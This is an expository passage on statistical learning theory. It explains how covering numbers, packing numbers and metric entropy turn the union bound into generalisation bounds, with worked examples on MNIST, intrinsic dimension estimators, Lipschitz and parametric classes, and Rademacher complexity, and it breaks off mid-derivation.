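# Covering numbers and metric entropy in generalisation bounds

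## What a generalisation bound says and why it needs a count

A generalisation bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that limits how far a trained model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Many such bounds rest on a covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a set. The logarithm of that number is the set's metric entropy. The set may consist of inputs, predictors or parameter settings, and covering it with balls allows a proof to handle an infinite set as if it were a finite list. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and many classical bounds then permit any error rate.

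### The learning problem

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, introduce the setting with the problem of predicting a coffee's quality, scored in tenths from 0 to 1, from six features such as acidity, price and origin. Nobody can taste every coffee, so the predictor has to come from a small table of coffees that people have already scored. In general, an input x is a list of features, a label y is the answer to predict, and an example is a pair (x, y). The theory assumes that one unknown probability distribution generates all examples, and that the n examples in the training set S are independent draws from it.

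A loss function attaches a penalty to each prediction. For classification the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose that the loss ℓ always lies between 0 and 1. A model f then has a training loss, which is its average loss on S, and an expected loss, which is its average loss over the whole distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference:

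L_S(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

gap(f) = L(f) − L_S(f)

With the zero-one loss, the training loss and the expected loss are both error rates. We can compute the training loss but not the expected loss, because we don't know the distribution. A bound is meant to limit the expected loss using quantities we can compute.

The assumptions can fail in practice. Petersen and Zech remark that the examples are often not independent, because personal taste and the stock of the local shop influence which coffees end up in the table. The distribution can also change, as in an example from Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, where a language model learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to handle Twitter. The standard theorems do not cover that case, but they do allow any distribution that stays the same. If the buyer never pays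 less than one euro for a coffee, the table contains no cheap coffee and the predictor may be useless on it. This hardly affects the expected loss, because the same habit keeps cheap coffee out of the future examples.

### One model, chosen in advance

Take a model that someone picked before looking at the data. Its losses on the n training examples are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean L(f), and the training loss is their average. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, limited the probability that such an average strays from its mean. For every t > 0,

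Pr[ L(f) − L_S(f) ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the same fact in the form of a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap(f) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as much data. The probability is over the draw of the training set, so at most one training set in twenty makes this particular model look better than it is by more than 1.2 points. Changing 1/δ to 2/δ gives a guarantee in both directions, covering training sets that make the model look worse than it is as well as better.

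### Why the inequality fails for a trained model

A trained model depends on its training data. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, warn that Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a function that depends on the data, and they give an extreme example. Suppose there are two labels, every input has one correct label, and no single input has positive probability. For a training set S, let the memoriser f_S be the function that returns the correct label on the n training inputs and the wrong label everywhere else. Its training error is 0. Its true error is 1, because a new input almost surely differs from all n training inputs. The gap between the two errors is therefore 1, the largest possible, for every training set and every n.

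This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because each training set produces a different f_S. If we fix one memoriser and draw a second training set, the function is wrong on every example in it, so its training error and true error are both 1 and the gap is 0. For any one function, training sets that give a large gap between training error and true error are rare, but those sets differ from function to function. A rich enough class contains, for every training set, some function with a large gap on that set.

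No sensible training procedure would return the memoriser, which is designed to err, but ordinary selection causes a milder version of the same problem. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once and sending the one with the best shot. This works tolerably with a handful of candidates, but among thousands of poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

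### The union bound

The remedy is to demand a guarantee that holds for all the candidates together. Suppose that there are M models, f_1 to f_M, and that the list was complete before the data arrived. Let B_j be the event that gap(f_j) is at least t. Hoeffding's inequality gives Pr[B_j] ≤ exp(−2nt²) for each j. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound, so

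Pr[ some f_j has a gap of at least t ] ≤ M exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t again, one finds that with probability at least 1 − δ every model on the list satisfies

gap(f) ≤ √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

Since this holds for every model at once, it holds for the selected model, whatever rule training uses to select it. This kind of guarantee is called uniform convergence.

Finite lists occur in practice, most often in validation, according to Seldin. Suppose an engineer trains 1,000 candidate models and picks the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set of 10,000 examples. The candidates do not depend on the validation set, so the theorem applies with M = 1,000 and n = 10,000. For δ = 0.05, ln(M/δ) is 9.9, and the gap is at most √(9.9/20,000) = 0.022. If the chosen model errs on 5% of the validation set, its expected error is at most about 7.2%.

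The number of models enters only through its logarithm, so long lists are cheap until they become astronomically long:

| Models M | ln(M/δ) | Bound on the gap (n = 10,000, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 0.029 |
| 2^10,000 | 6,934 | 0.59 |
| 2^28,850 | 20,000 | 1.00 |

Bousquet and colleagues interpret log M as the number of bits needed to specify one function in the class. On this interpretation, the bound for 10,000 examples becomes useless once specifying a function takes about 28,850 bits, or just under three bits per example.

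The bound shrinks faster with n when the selected model makes no training errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for the case where some model in the class is always right. A model with true error above t makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is below exp(−tn). Summing over M models bounds the true error by ln(M/δ)/n, so the count still enters through its logarithm. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.1%, compared with 2.2% from the general formula.

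### Vacuous and informative bounds

Seldin also gives an example where the count is too large. The task is to predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the training set is n random draws from them, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" or "odd" to the students, so M = 2^(2n). Some assignment fits the training set perfectly. Its predictions for the students who were not drawn, at least half of the total, are only guesses, so its expected error is at least 1/4. The union bound on the gap between training error and expected error is at least √(ln 2), about 0.83.

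That statement is true but useless, because tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5. Such a bound is called vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes a vacuous bound as a trivial upper limit on the true error, such as one above 100%. A stricter standard is the loss of random guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes and 0.9 for ten. A bound is informative if it is below the trivial value. This comparison uses the limit on the expected loss, which is the training loss plus the limit on the gap.

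### From a list to a count at finite resolution

If the weights of a neural network are treated as real numbers, a class of networks is infinite, and so is ln M. In practice, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out, a computer stores weights in floating point, so only finitely many networks exist for a given architecture. Simply counting them does not help much, though. P weights of 32 bits each allow up to 2^(32P) networks, which makes ln M about 22P. The union bound then falls below 1 only with more than 11 training examples per weight, and below 0.5 only with more than 44.

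One alternative to treating all models alike is to give each model f its own share p(f) of the failure probability δ. The union bound still works if the shares add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the data. The bound for f then contains ln(1/p(f)) in place of ln M. A model with a short description can have a large share, which makes this term small. Compression bounds, such as those in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), build on this idea.

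Covering numbers address another weakness in the argument: the union bound adds up probabilities as if the bad events never overlapped. Bousquet and colleagues list this among the things to improve. Two networks whose weights differ only in the eighth decimal place make almost the same predictions, so almost the same training sets are misleading for both, and the union bound counts nearly the same event twice. Instead, we can choose a radius, pick finitely many representatives such that every model in the class lies within that radius of one of them, and apply the union bound to the representatives. Petersen and Zech take this route for networks with bounded weights. A smaller radius requires more representatives, but a larger one makes them approximate their neighbours less closely, so a good bound has to balance the two.

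Counting parameters is not a substitute for covering the class. The family sgn(sin(tx)), which both Bousquet and colleagues and Zhao use as a warning, has a single real parameter t, yet for any n there are n points on the line that it can label in all 2^n ways. At a fine enough resolution, the class therefore has 2^n distinct members on those points, and the union bound gives no useful guarantee.

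### What there is to cover

The representatives need not be predictors. In the argument above they are, and the result is uniform convergence over a function class.

A cover of the inputs leads to a different kind of bound, based on algorithmic robustness. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines a training procedure as robust if the space of labelled examples can be divided into K cells so that the trained model's loss at a training point is close to its loss at every other point in the same cell. K is the number of regions of data and doesn't depend on how many models training could have produced.

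The parameters are a third candidate. One can place a net of representatives over a set of weight vectors and apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the net. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from the observation that the resulting bound is vacuous for deep networks when the set is the whole parameter space. The weights that a training run visits form a much smaller set, which should need a much smaller net. However, that set depends on the training data, so the same problem arises as with the memoriser, and the proof has to account for the dependence in some other way.

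These covers support different kinds of bounds. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every function in the class, including functions that training would never return, which Bousquet and colleagues name as a possible source of looseness. If a class contains a memoriser for every training set, it cannot have a uniform bound below 1, however well the training procedure behaves. A bound for one trained model avoids this problem. The robustness bound is of this type, as are the stability bounds that Zhao contrasts with class-wide ones. Stability bounds depend on how much replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss. However, proving a bound for one trained model requires using some property of the training procedure or of the model it returned, and that property may be hard to verify for a large network.

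## Covering numbers, packing numbers and metric entropy

The same definition of a cover applies to inputs, predictors and weight vectors because it uses only distances. A metric space is a set with a distance ρ(x, y) between any two of its points. The distance is zero exactly when the points coincide, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, ρ(x, z) ≤ ρ(x, y) + ρ(y, z). For two images, the distance might be the Euclidean one. For two predictors f and g, a common choice is the supremum distance, the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs x.

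### Covers

Let X be a set in a metric space and r a positive number. A cover of X at radius r is a set of points, called centres, such that every point of X lies within r of at least one centre. The covering number N(X, r) is the size of the smallest cover, or equivalently the smallest number of closed balls of radius r that together contain X. Some sets, such as the real line, have no finite cover at any radius.

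Authors differ on where the centres may lie. *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of empirical processes* (2020) requires them to belong to X, which makes the cover internal. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) allows them anywhere in the surrounding space, which makes it external. At radius 1, one external centre at 0 covers the set {−1, 1} on the real line, but an internal cover needs both points. Adding 0 to the set reduces its internal covering number from two to one, whereas external covering numbers never decrease when a set grows.

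The difference matters little, because a factor of two in the radius makes up for it:

N_ext(X, r) ≤ N_int(X, r) ≤ N_ext(X, r/2).

The first inequality holds because every internal cover is also an external one. For the second, take an external cover at radius r/2, discard any ball that contains no point of X, and move each remaining centre to a point of X inside its ball. The old centre is within r/2 of the new centre and of every point in the ball, so the new centre is within r of every point in the ball. Below, N(X, r) is the internal covering number unless stated otherwise.

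### Packings

To show that a covering number is small, it is enough to exhibit a cover. Showing that it is large is harder, since that is a statement about all possible covers, and packings are the usual tool. A packing at radius r is a set of points of X that are pairwise more than r apart. The packing number pack(X, r) is the largest size of such a set. The two numbers agree up to a factor of two in the radius:

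pack(X, 2r) ≤ N(X, r) ≤ pack(X, r).

For the right-hand inequality, take a largest packing at radius r. Every point of X is within r of some point in the packing, since otherwise we could add it and get a larger packing. The packing is therefore a cover at radius r. For the left-hand inequality, two points more than 2r apart cannot share a ball of radius r, by the triangle inequality, so every cover at radius r needs a separate ball for each point of a packing at radius 2r. This half of the proof works wherever the centres lie, so it also holds for external covers.

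The factor depends on whether the definition requires points to be more than r apart or at least r apart. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* uses *at least*, and then a factor of 2 is not enough, because −1 and 1 are exactly 2 apart and both lie in the closed ball of radius 1 around 0. Any factor above 2 works, and the paper uses 3.

### Metric entropy and its rival meanings

From here on, metric entropy means the natural logarithm of the covering number, ln N(X, r). With base 2 instead, log₂ N(X, r), rounded up, is the number of bits needed to locate any point of X to within r. That many bits are enough to number the centres of a smallest cover, and every point lies within r of one of them. Fewer bits are not enough, because B bits can name at most 2^B centres. Bousquet and colleagues interpreted log M in the same way for finite lists, without the resolution r.

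The term has several other uses, so it pays to check which one an author has in mind:

- *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) takes the logarithm of the packing number, a convention it describes as "slightly unusual". Some reference works give the name to the packing count itself, with no logarithm.
- Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, turn the relation round. Their metric entropy is the smallest radius at which 2^m balls can cover the set, so it is a length and not a count.
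- In the theory of dynamical systems, metric entropy is the rate at which a system that evolves in time generates information.

The first two contain the same information as the covering number, up to a factor of two in the radius for packings. The third is a different quantity.

The notion comes from Soviet mathematics of the 1950s. Mao and Xu credit Kolmogorov and Uspenskii with introducing it, and *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (2022) traces the method of counting smooth functions by approximating them with piecewise polynomials to a 1955 paper by Kolmogorov. The standard reference is a paper by Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, published in Russian in 1959 and in English in 1961. Its title refers to the ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces, which are the logarithms of their covering and packing numbers. *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding*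 (2012) follows Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's argument to count Lipschitz functions.

### The volume of a ball

Comparing volumes gives upper and lower bounds on the covering number of a ball of radius R in d dimensions. In any norm, a ball of radius r has volume c·r^d, where c depends on the norm and on d.

If N balls of radius r cover the large ball, their total volume is at least as large, so N·c·r^d ≥ c·R^d and N ≥ (R/r)^d. For the other direction, take a largest packing at radius r. The balls of radius r/2 around its points have no interior points in common, and they all lie inside a ball of radius R + r/2. Hence the number of points is at most (R + r/2)^d / (r/2)^d, and since the packing is also a cover,

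(R/r)^d ≤ N(r) ≤ (1 + 2R/r)^d.

With R = 1 and r = 0.1, the lower and upper bounds are 100 and 441 in the plane, and 10^10 and about 1.7 × 10^13 in ten dimensions. Because the constant c cancels, the same bounds hold in every norm, provided that the set and the small balls are defined by the same norm. The metric entropy lies between d ln(R/r) and d ln(1 + 2R/r), so it grows in proportion to the dimension but only logarithmically as r shrinks.

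### The cube and the choice of distance

Inputs to an image classifier usually lie in a cube, because software scales every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Cut each side of [0,1]^d into ten equal parts. The cube falls into

K = 10^d

cells of side 0.1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784 and K = 10^784. Its training set has 60,000 images, so at this resolution nearly every cell is empty.

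These cells are balls of radius 0.05 in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two images by the pixel in which they differ most and whose balls are cubes. The centres of the cells therefore form a cover at radius 0.05. No smaller cover exists at this radius, because each ball has volume 10^(−d) and the whole cube has volume 1, so at least 10^d balls are needed.

Two images in the same cell of the cube differ by at most 0.1 in each of the 784 pixels, but their Euclidean distance can be as large as 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The formula for the volume of a Euclidean ball gives the following counts for the cube under this distance.

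| Distance | Radius | Balls needed to cover [0,1]^784 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 0.05 | exactly 10^784 |
| Euclidean | 0.05 | at least 10^1673 |
| Euclidean | 1.4 | between 10^538 and 10^784 |

A radius should therefore be read relative to the distance used and the set's diameter under that distance. The Euclidean diameter of this cube is 28, while its maximum-norm diameter is 1. In *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond*, Zhang and Kileel (2023) attribute a factor of √d in one of their bounds to this difference, since they cover sets in a cube with Euclidean balls.

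Neither the Euclidean nor the maximum-norm distance corresponds well to how people see images. Shifting a drawing of a black line on white paper by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, so the maximum-norm distance between the two drawings is 1, the largest possible, yet they look the same. Perceptual distances are designed to match human vision better, for example by comparing the internal activations that two images produce in a trained network. A distance that places shifted copies close together needs fewer balls, since one ball can hold many copies. But a bound can use the smaller count only if the classifier's loss also changes little between perceptually close images, and a classifier can be sensitive to changes that people cannot see. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) note in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* that the choice of distance determines how efficiently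 one can cover the inputs, and then use the Euclidean distance.

### Intrinsic dimension

The count of 10^784 covers every possible array of pixels, most of which look like noise. Real images occupy a far smaller part of the cube, and a dimension defined through covering numbers expresses how much smaller. The Minkowski dimension of a set X is the exponent k with which its covering number grows as the radius shrinks:

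k = lim ln N(X, r) / ln(1/r) as r → 0.

If the limit does not exist, k is defined by the upper limit, which Zhang and Kileel call the entropy dimension. A cube or ball in d dimensions has k = d, a smooth curve has k = 1 whatever the dimension of the space containing it, and any finite set has k = 0. Replacing covers by packings, or internal covers by external ones, leaves k unchanged, because these numbers bound one another after r changes by at most a factor of two, which changes log(1/r) only by a constant.

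Sokolić and colleagues list covering numbers for three common models of structured data:

- A mixture of Q Gaussians, each spread over at most k dimensions, needs Q(1 + 2/r)^k balls. This is the volume bound for a unit ball in k dimensions, once for each component, so it presupposes data scaled to length at most 1.
- A k-sparse signal is a combination of at most k vectors out of a fixed dictionary of Q. Such signals need C(Q, k)(1 + 2/r)^k balls, where the binomial coefficient C(Q, k) counts the possible choices of vectors.
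- A regular k-dimensional manifold, meaning a smooth curved surface of dimension k, needs (C/r)^k balls, where the constant C depends on its size and shape.

For r = 0.1 and k = 10, the first formula gives 1.7 × 10^14 balls for ten Gaussians, and the second gives about 4 × 10^35 for a dictionary of 784 vectors. The manifold needs 10^10 balls if C = 1, but 10^20 if C = 10. All of these are far smaller than 10^784, but the two manifold counts show that the dimension alone does not determine the number of balls. The count is proportional to C^k, and the Minkowski dimension, being a limit, does not depend on C.

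The doubling dimension of a metric space is the smallest k such that every ball, whatever its radius, can be covered by 2^k balls of half that radius. Applying this repeatedly bounds the covering number at every radius. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2011) uses the resulting estimate N(X, r) ≤ (2/r)^k for a space of diameter 1. However, a single region that needs many smaller balls to cover it at a single scale can raise the doubling dimension of the whole space.

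### Measuring the dimension of images and text

Box counting estimates k by covering the data at several radii and taking the slope of ln N against ln(1/r). *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski et al., 2026) lists it among the classical methods. It needs a lot of data. With 60,000 points from a ten-dimensional set of unit size, (1/r)^10 reaches 60,000 when r is about 0.33, and at smaller radii there are too few points to show how the count continues to grow.

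Most current estimators of intrinsic dimension use nearest neighbours instead. Near a typical point of a k-dimensional set, the number of data points within distance t grows like t^k. Let u be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. Then u exceeds any value s > 1 with probability s^(−k), and ln u has mean 1/k. The TwoNN estimator is therefore one divided by the average of ln u over the data. The Levina–Bickel maximum-likelihood estimator applies the same idea to more neighbours. The second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first in ten dimensions and about 1% farther in a hundred, so the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the distances.

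Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension roughly agree. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects earlier estimates of 7 to 13, 9, and at most 10. It also reports that an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then restores its input, can reconstruct the images accurately from only 5 numbers each. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) gives 8 to 11 as the consensus, but finds that the estimate for images of the digit 1 ranges from 8 to 13 depending on the scale of measurement. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 6,742 images of that digit. Six gave values between 7.9 and 13.0, and the other two gave 15.4 and 84.7. On 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which vary only in two camera angles and the direction of the light, the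 same eight gave values between 3.5 and 25.7, where the expected answer is 3.

These disagreements about k greatly change the number of balls, because k is an exponent. When C/r = 10, k = 8 gives 10^8 balls and k = 13 gives 10^13.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that nearest-neighbour estimators also have a systematic error, falling further below the true value as the dimension rises. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) attributes this to the distance between neighbours, since in high dimension even the nearest are separated by a sizeable fraction of the width of the whole set. Estimators that use the angles between neighbours err in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues test a method that combines distances and angles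 on artificial data of dimension 70 whose points differ widely in length. The original version returns 22.8, and a version that ignores shifts in the average angle returns 66.7. On the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they find that evening out differences in contrast between images beforehand narrows the gap between the two versions, so published values for photographs depend on the preprocessing.

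Ong and colleagues prove that, as the sample size goes to infinity, their estimator converges to the true dimension for any distribution on a smooth manifold whose density is bounded above and away from zero. For realistic sample sizes they calibrate the estimator on simulated Gaussian points, and for most of their real data sets they calibrate it on dimensions 10 to 40, which assumes the dimension is already roughly known.

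A model must turn text into vectors before its dimension can be estimated, and *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that its results may change with the choice of model. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, studied the vectors that language models store for each vocabulary item, or token. In the Pythia family, the Levina–Bickel estimate rises from 27 to 122 as the models grow from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Quemy shows that this rise is an artefact of a few hundred very short vectors near the origin. In high dimension, two ordinary vectors of length a are about 1.4a apart, but each is only about a away from every short vector. The two nearest neighbours of an ordinary vector are therefore both short vectors, at almost equal distances, and a ratio of distances near 1 produces a high estimate. Removing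 the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the estimates for all sizes of Pythia to between about 10 and 17, while removing a random tenth raised them slightly. Scaling all vectors to the same length, so that distance depends only on angle, also gave estimates in about this range.

Schulte and Rügamer raise an objection of principle about measurements inside networks. Many studies report that the dimension of a network's activations rises through the early layers. Yet almost every standard layer is a Lipschitz function: it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L. Such a function f turns a cover of X at radius r into a cover of f(X) at radius Lr, so

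N(f(X), Lr) ≤ N(X, r),

and the Minkowski dimension cannot increase. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for two related notions, the Hausdorff dimension and the pointwise dimension, the second of which is what the estimators target. They conclude that the rising curves record something else, which in language models they link to the spreading of activations over more directions. They also note that a vocabulary is finite, so that a table of token vectors strictly has dimension 0. The useful quantity for a bound is then the covering number at the radius in question, for which an estimated dimension is only a proxy.

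The pointwise dimension is the exponent with which the *probability* of a small ball shrinks with its radius, so it ignores parts of the set where data rarely fall. The Minkowski dimension is defined by covering numbers, which count those parts in full. If one image in a million comes from a region of dimension 100, that region dominates the covering number at small enough radii but has almost no effect on nearest-neighbour estimates.

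### The metric entropy of Lipschitz functions

Covers of inputs and covers of predictors are closely linked. Let F be the class of functions from X to [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant at most L, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·ρ(x, y), and measure distances in F by the supremum distance. For ε up to 1/3,

ln 2 · pack(X, 6ε/L) ≤ ln N(F, ε) ≤ N(X, ε/(2L)) · ln⌈1/ε⌉,

where ⌈1/ε⌉ is 1/ε rounded up and the centres of the cover of F may be any functions on X. The logarithm of the number of functions is thus comparable to the plain number of balls in the input space, at radius about ε/L.

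The upper bound comes from a simplified form of an argument by Gottlieb and colleagues. Take a cover of X at radius ε/(2L) with N centres, and divide X into N cells by assigning each input to a centre within that radius. Split [0, 1] into ⌈1/ε⌉ intervals of length at most ε. Given f in F, let g be the step function whose value on each cell is the midpoint of the interval containing f's value at the cell's centre. On any cell, f differs from its value at the centre by at most L × ε/(2L) = ε/2, and rounding to the midpoint adds at most ε/2 more, so g lies within ε of f. Each of the N cells has ⌈1/ε⌉ possible values, so there are at most ⌈1/ε⌉^N step functions. Gottlieb and colleagues use Lipschitz functions as centres instead of step functions, and get the bound (8/ε)^N with N taken at radius ε/(8L).

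For the lower bound, *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* builds many functions that are far apart. It takes a largest packing x₁, …, x_N of X at radius 6ε/L and places a hat function around each x_j, with height 3ε at x_j and slope L down to zero at distance 3ε/L. The points are far enough apart that no two hats overlap. Switching each hat on or off independently gives 2^N functions, each the maximum of the hats that are on, or zero if none is. Each has Lipschitz constant at most L, because a maximum of functions with Lipschitz constant L does too. Any two of the 2^N functions differ by 3ε at the peak of some hat, so they form a packing of F at radius 2ε, and the inequality between packings and covers gives N(F, ε) ≥ 2^N.

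The factor ln⌈1/ε⌉ in the upper bound is unnecessary if X is connected, like an interval or a cube. The step functions above may jump arbitrarily between neighbouring cells, but a Lipschitz function cannot. For functions on [0, 1] with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are ten cells and ten levels. The level changes by at most one step from one cell to the next, so each cell after the first has only three options, and the count falls from 10^10 to 10 × 3^9 = 196,830. *Quantitative concentration inequalities on sample path space for mean field interaction* uses this counting step for paths in time. In higher dimensions, the same argument works if we visit the cells in an order where each new cell touches an earlier one. Gottlieb and colleagues attribute the general result without the logarithmic factor to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov.

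The constant relating the two sides of the inequality is large in high dimension, because their radii differ by a factor of 12, which changes the count by about 12^k in a k-dimensional space. For MNIST-sized inputs, with the maximum norm, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the metric entropy is between 7 × 10^235 and 2.3 × 10^784. Even the lower value is far too large for the union bound, which is useful only when ln M is small compared with the number of training examples. If the inputs lie on a ten-dimensional manifold, the entropy is of order (CL/ε)^10.

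### Classes with P parameters

The metric entropy of a class with P parameters grows much more slowly. Suppose the parameters lie in [−1, 1]^P and changing every parameter by at most s changes the function by at most Λs in the supremum distance. Then a cover of the parameters at radius ε/Λ in the maximum norm gives a cover of the class at radius ε. As with the image cube, a grid does this with ⌈Λ/ε⌉ points per parameter, so the metric entropy is at most P ln⌈Λ/ε⌉.

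Halving ε therefore adds about P ln 2, or one bit per parameter, to the entropy of the parametric class, but multiplies the entropy of a Lipschitz class on a k-dimensional input set by about 2^k. The table compares (1/ε)^10, the order of the Lipschitz class's entropy when k = 10 and L = 1, with P ln(Λ/ε) for P = 10^6 and Λ = 1,000.

| ε | Lipschitz class | Class with P parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 million | 8.3 million |
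| 0.1 | 10^10 | 9.2 million |
| 0.05 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 9.9 million |
| 0.01 | 10^20 | 11.5 million |

The Lipschitz class is smaller than the parametric class at a coarse resolution and larger by many orders of magnitude at a fine one. The parametric class has Minkowski dimension at most P, while the Lipschitz class has infinite dimension.

The argument needs a finite Λ. Mao and Xu give an extreme example without one. The functions θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊·⌋ rounds down, have three real parameters and can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] to any accuracy, so their covering number in the supremum distance is infinite at every radius. For neural networks with bounded weights, Λ is finite but can grow quickly with depth, which is one reason sharp covering numbers for networks are harder to derive.

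A network stored in B bits can represent at most 2^B functions, so the lower bound for Lipschitz functions also limits what a network of a given size can approximate. An architecture needs at least 2^784 bits, or about 3 × 10^234 32-bit weights, to approximate to within 0.1 every function on [0,1]^784 with L = 1 (maximum norm) and values in [0, 1]. No one could build a network that large, so real networks can represent only a tiny part of the Lipschitz class.

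## From a cover of the function class to a uniform-convergence bound

A cover extends the union bound from a finite list of models to an infinite class. The simplest version uses a single radius. Two refinements, measuring distances only on the training data and combining covers at many radii, give bounds that shrink faster as n grows, though often with larger constants.

### The argument at one radius

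Each predictor f has a loss function g(z) = ℓ(f(x), y), where z = (x, y) is an example and the loss is between 0 and 1. Let G be the set of these loss functions for all predictors in the class, and let gap(g) be the gap of the corresponding predictor. If the loss changes by no more than the prediction does, as with the absolute error |f(x) − y|, then a cover of the predictors at radius ε in the supremum distance gives a cover of G at the same radius.

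1. Fix ε before the data arrive, and take a smallest cover of G, with N(G, ε) centres.
2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the centres. With probability at least 1 − δ, every centre has a gap of at most √((ln N(G, ε) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).
3. Take any g in G and a centre h within ε of it. The two functions differ by at most ε on every example, so their expected losses differ by at most ε, and so do their training losses. Hence gap(g) ≤ gap(h) + 2ε.

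With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class therefore satisfies

gap(f) ≤ 2ε + √( (ln N(G, ε) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Covering numbers in the supremum distance do not depend on the data, so we can choose the ε that minimises the right-hand side. For a class with P parameters, the metric entropy is at most about P ln(Λ/ε), where Λ limits how fast the function changes with its parameters. The entropy grows so slowly as ε shrinks that ε = 1/√n is a reasonable choice. With P = 1,000, Λ = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the entropy is 13,816 and the bound is 0.002 + 0.083 = 0.085. Petersen and Zech make the same choice of ε for networks with bounded weights. Their bound has a term of order P ln n under the root, plus a term that grows with depth.

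For Lipschitz functions of d inputs, the entropy is of order (1/ε)^d, so ε has to be much larger. The two terms balance when ε is of order n^(−1/(d+2)), and the bound shrinks at that rate.

### Measuring distances on the training points

The supremum distance can be far too strict. For example, consider the class of classifiers that predict 1 if a number x is at least t and 0 otherwise, with one classifier for each threshold t. Any two of them disagree on the inputs between their thresholds, so they are at distance 1, and the class has no finite cover at any radius below 1. But n training inputs divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals, and thresholds in the same interval give the same predictions on the training set, so the class has at most n + 1 different members on the training data.

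Step 3 needs the two functions to be close on the training points, to compare their training losses, and close on average over the whole distribution, to compare their expected losses. Symmetrisation removes the second requirement. It replaces the expected loss with the average loss on a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ, which exists only in the proof and is often called a ghost sample. The expected loss of g is the mean of its average loss over ghost samples, and the supremum of a mean is at most the mean of the supremum. Therefore

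E sup_g gap(g) ≤ E sup_g (1/n) Σ [g(z′_i) − g(z_i)].

Since z_i and z′_i are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing on the right except the sign of the i-th term. We may therefore multiply each term by a random sign σ_i, equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. Splitting the sum into its two halves, which have the same expected supremum, gives

E sup_g gap(g) ≤ 2 E R̂_S(G), where R̂_S(G) = E_σ sup_g (1/n) Σ σ_i g(z_i).

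The Rademacher complexity R̂_S(G) of G on the training set S measures how well the best function in the class correlates with random signs σ_i. For a single function it is 0. If the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the training points, then for any signs some g equals 1 exactly where σ_i = +1, so the Rademacher complexity is 1/2 and the bound on the gap is 1. This happens for a class that contains a memoriser for every training set.

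To turn the expectation into a high-probability statement, the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which generalises Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent variables that changes little when one of them changes. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, and it changes R̂_S(G) by at most 1/n too. Applying the inequality to both quantities, with failure probability δ/2 each, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor satisfies

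gap(f) ≤ 2 R̂_S(G) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term is 0.041. The first depends only on the training set and the class, so a cover on the training points is enough to bound it. The relevant distance is the root-mean-square difference on S,

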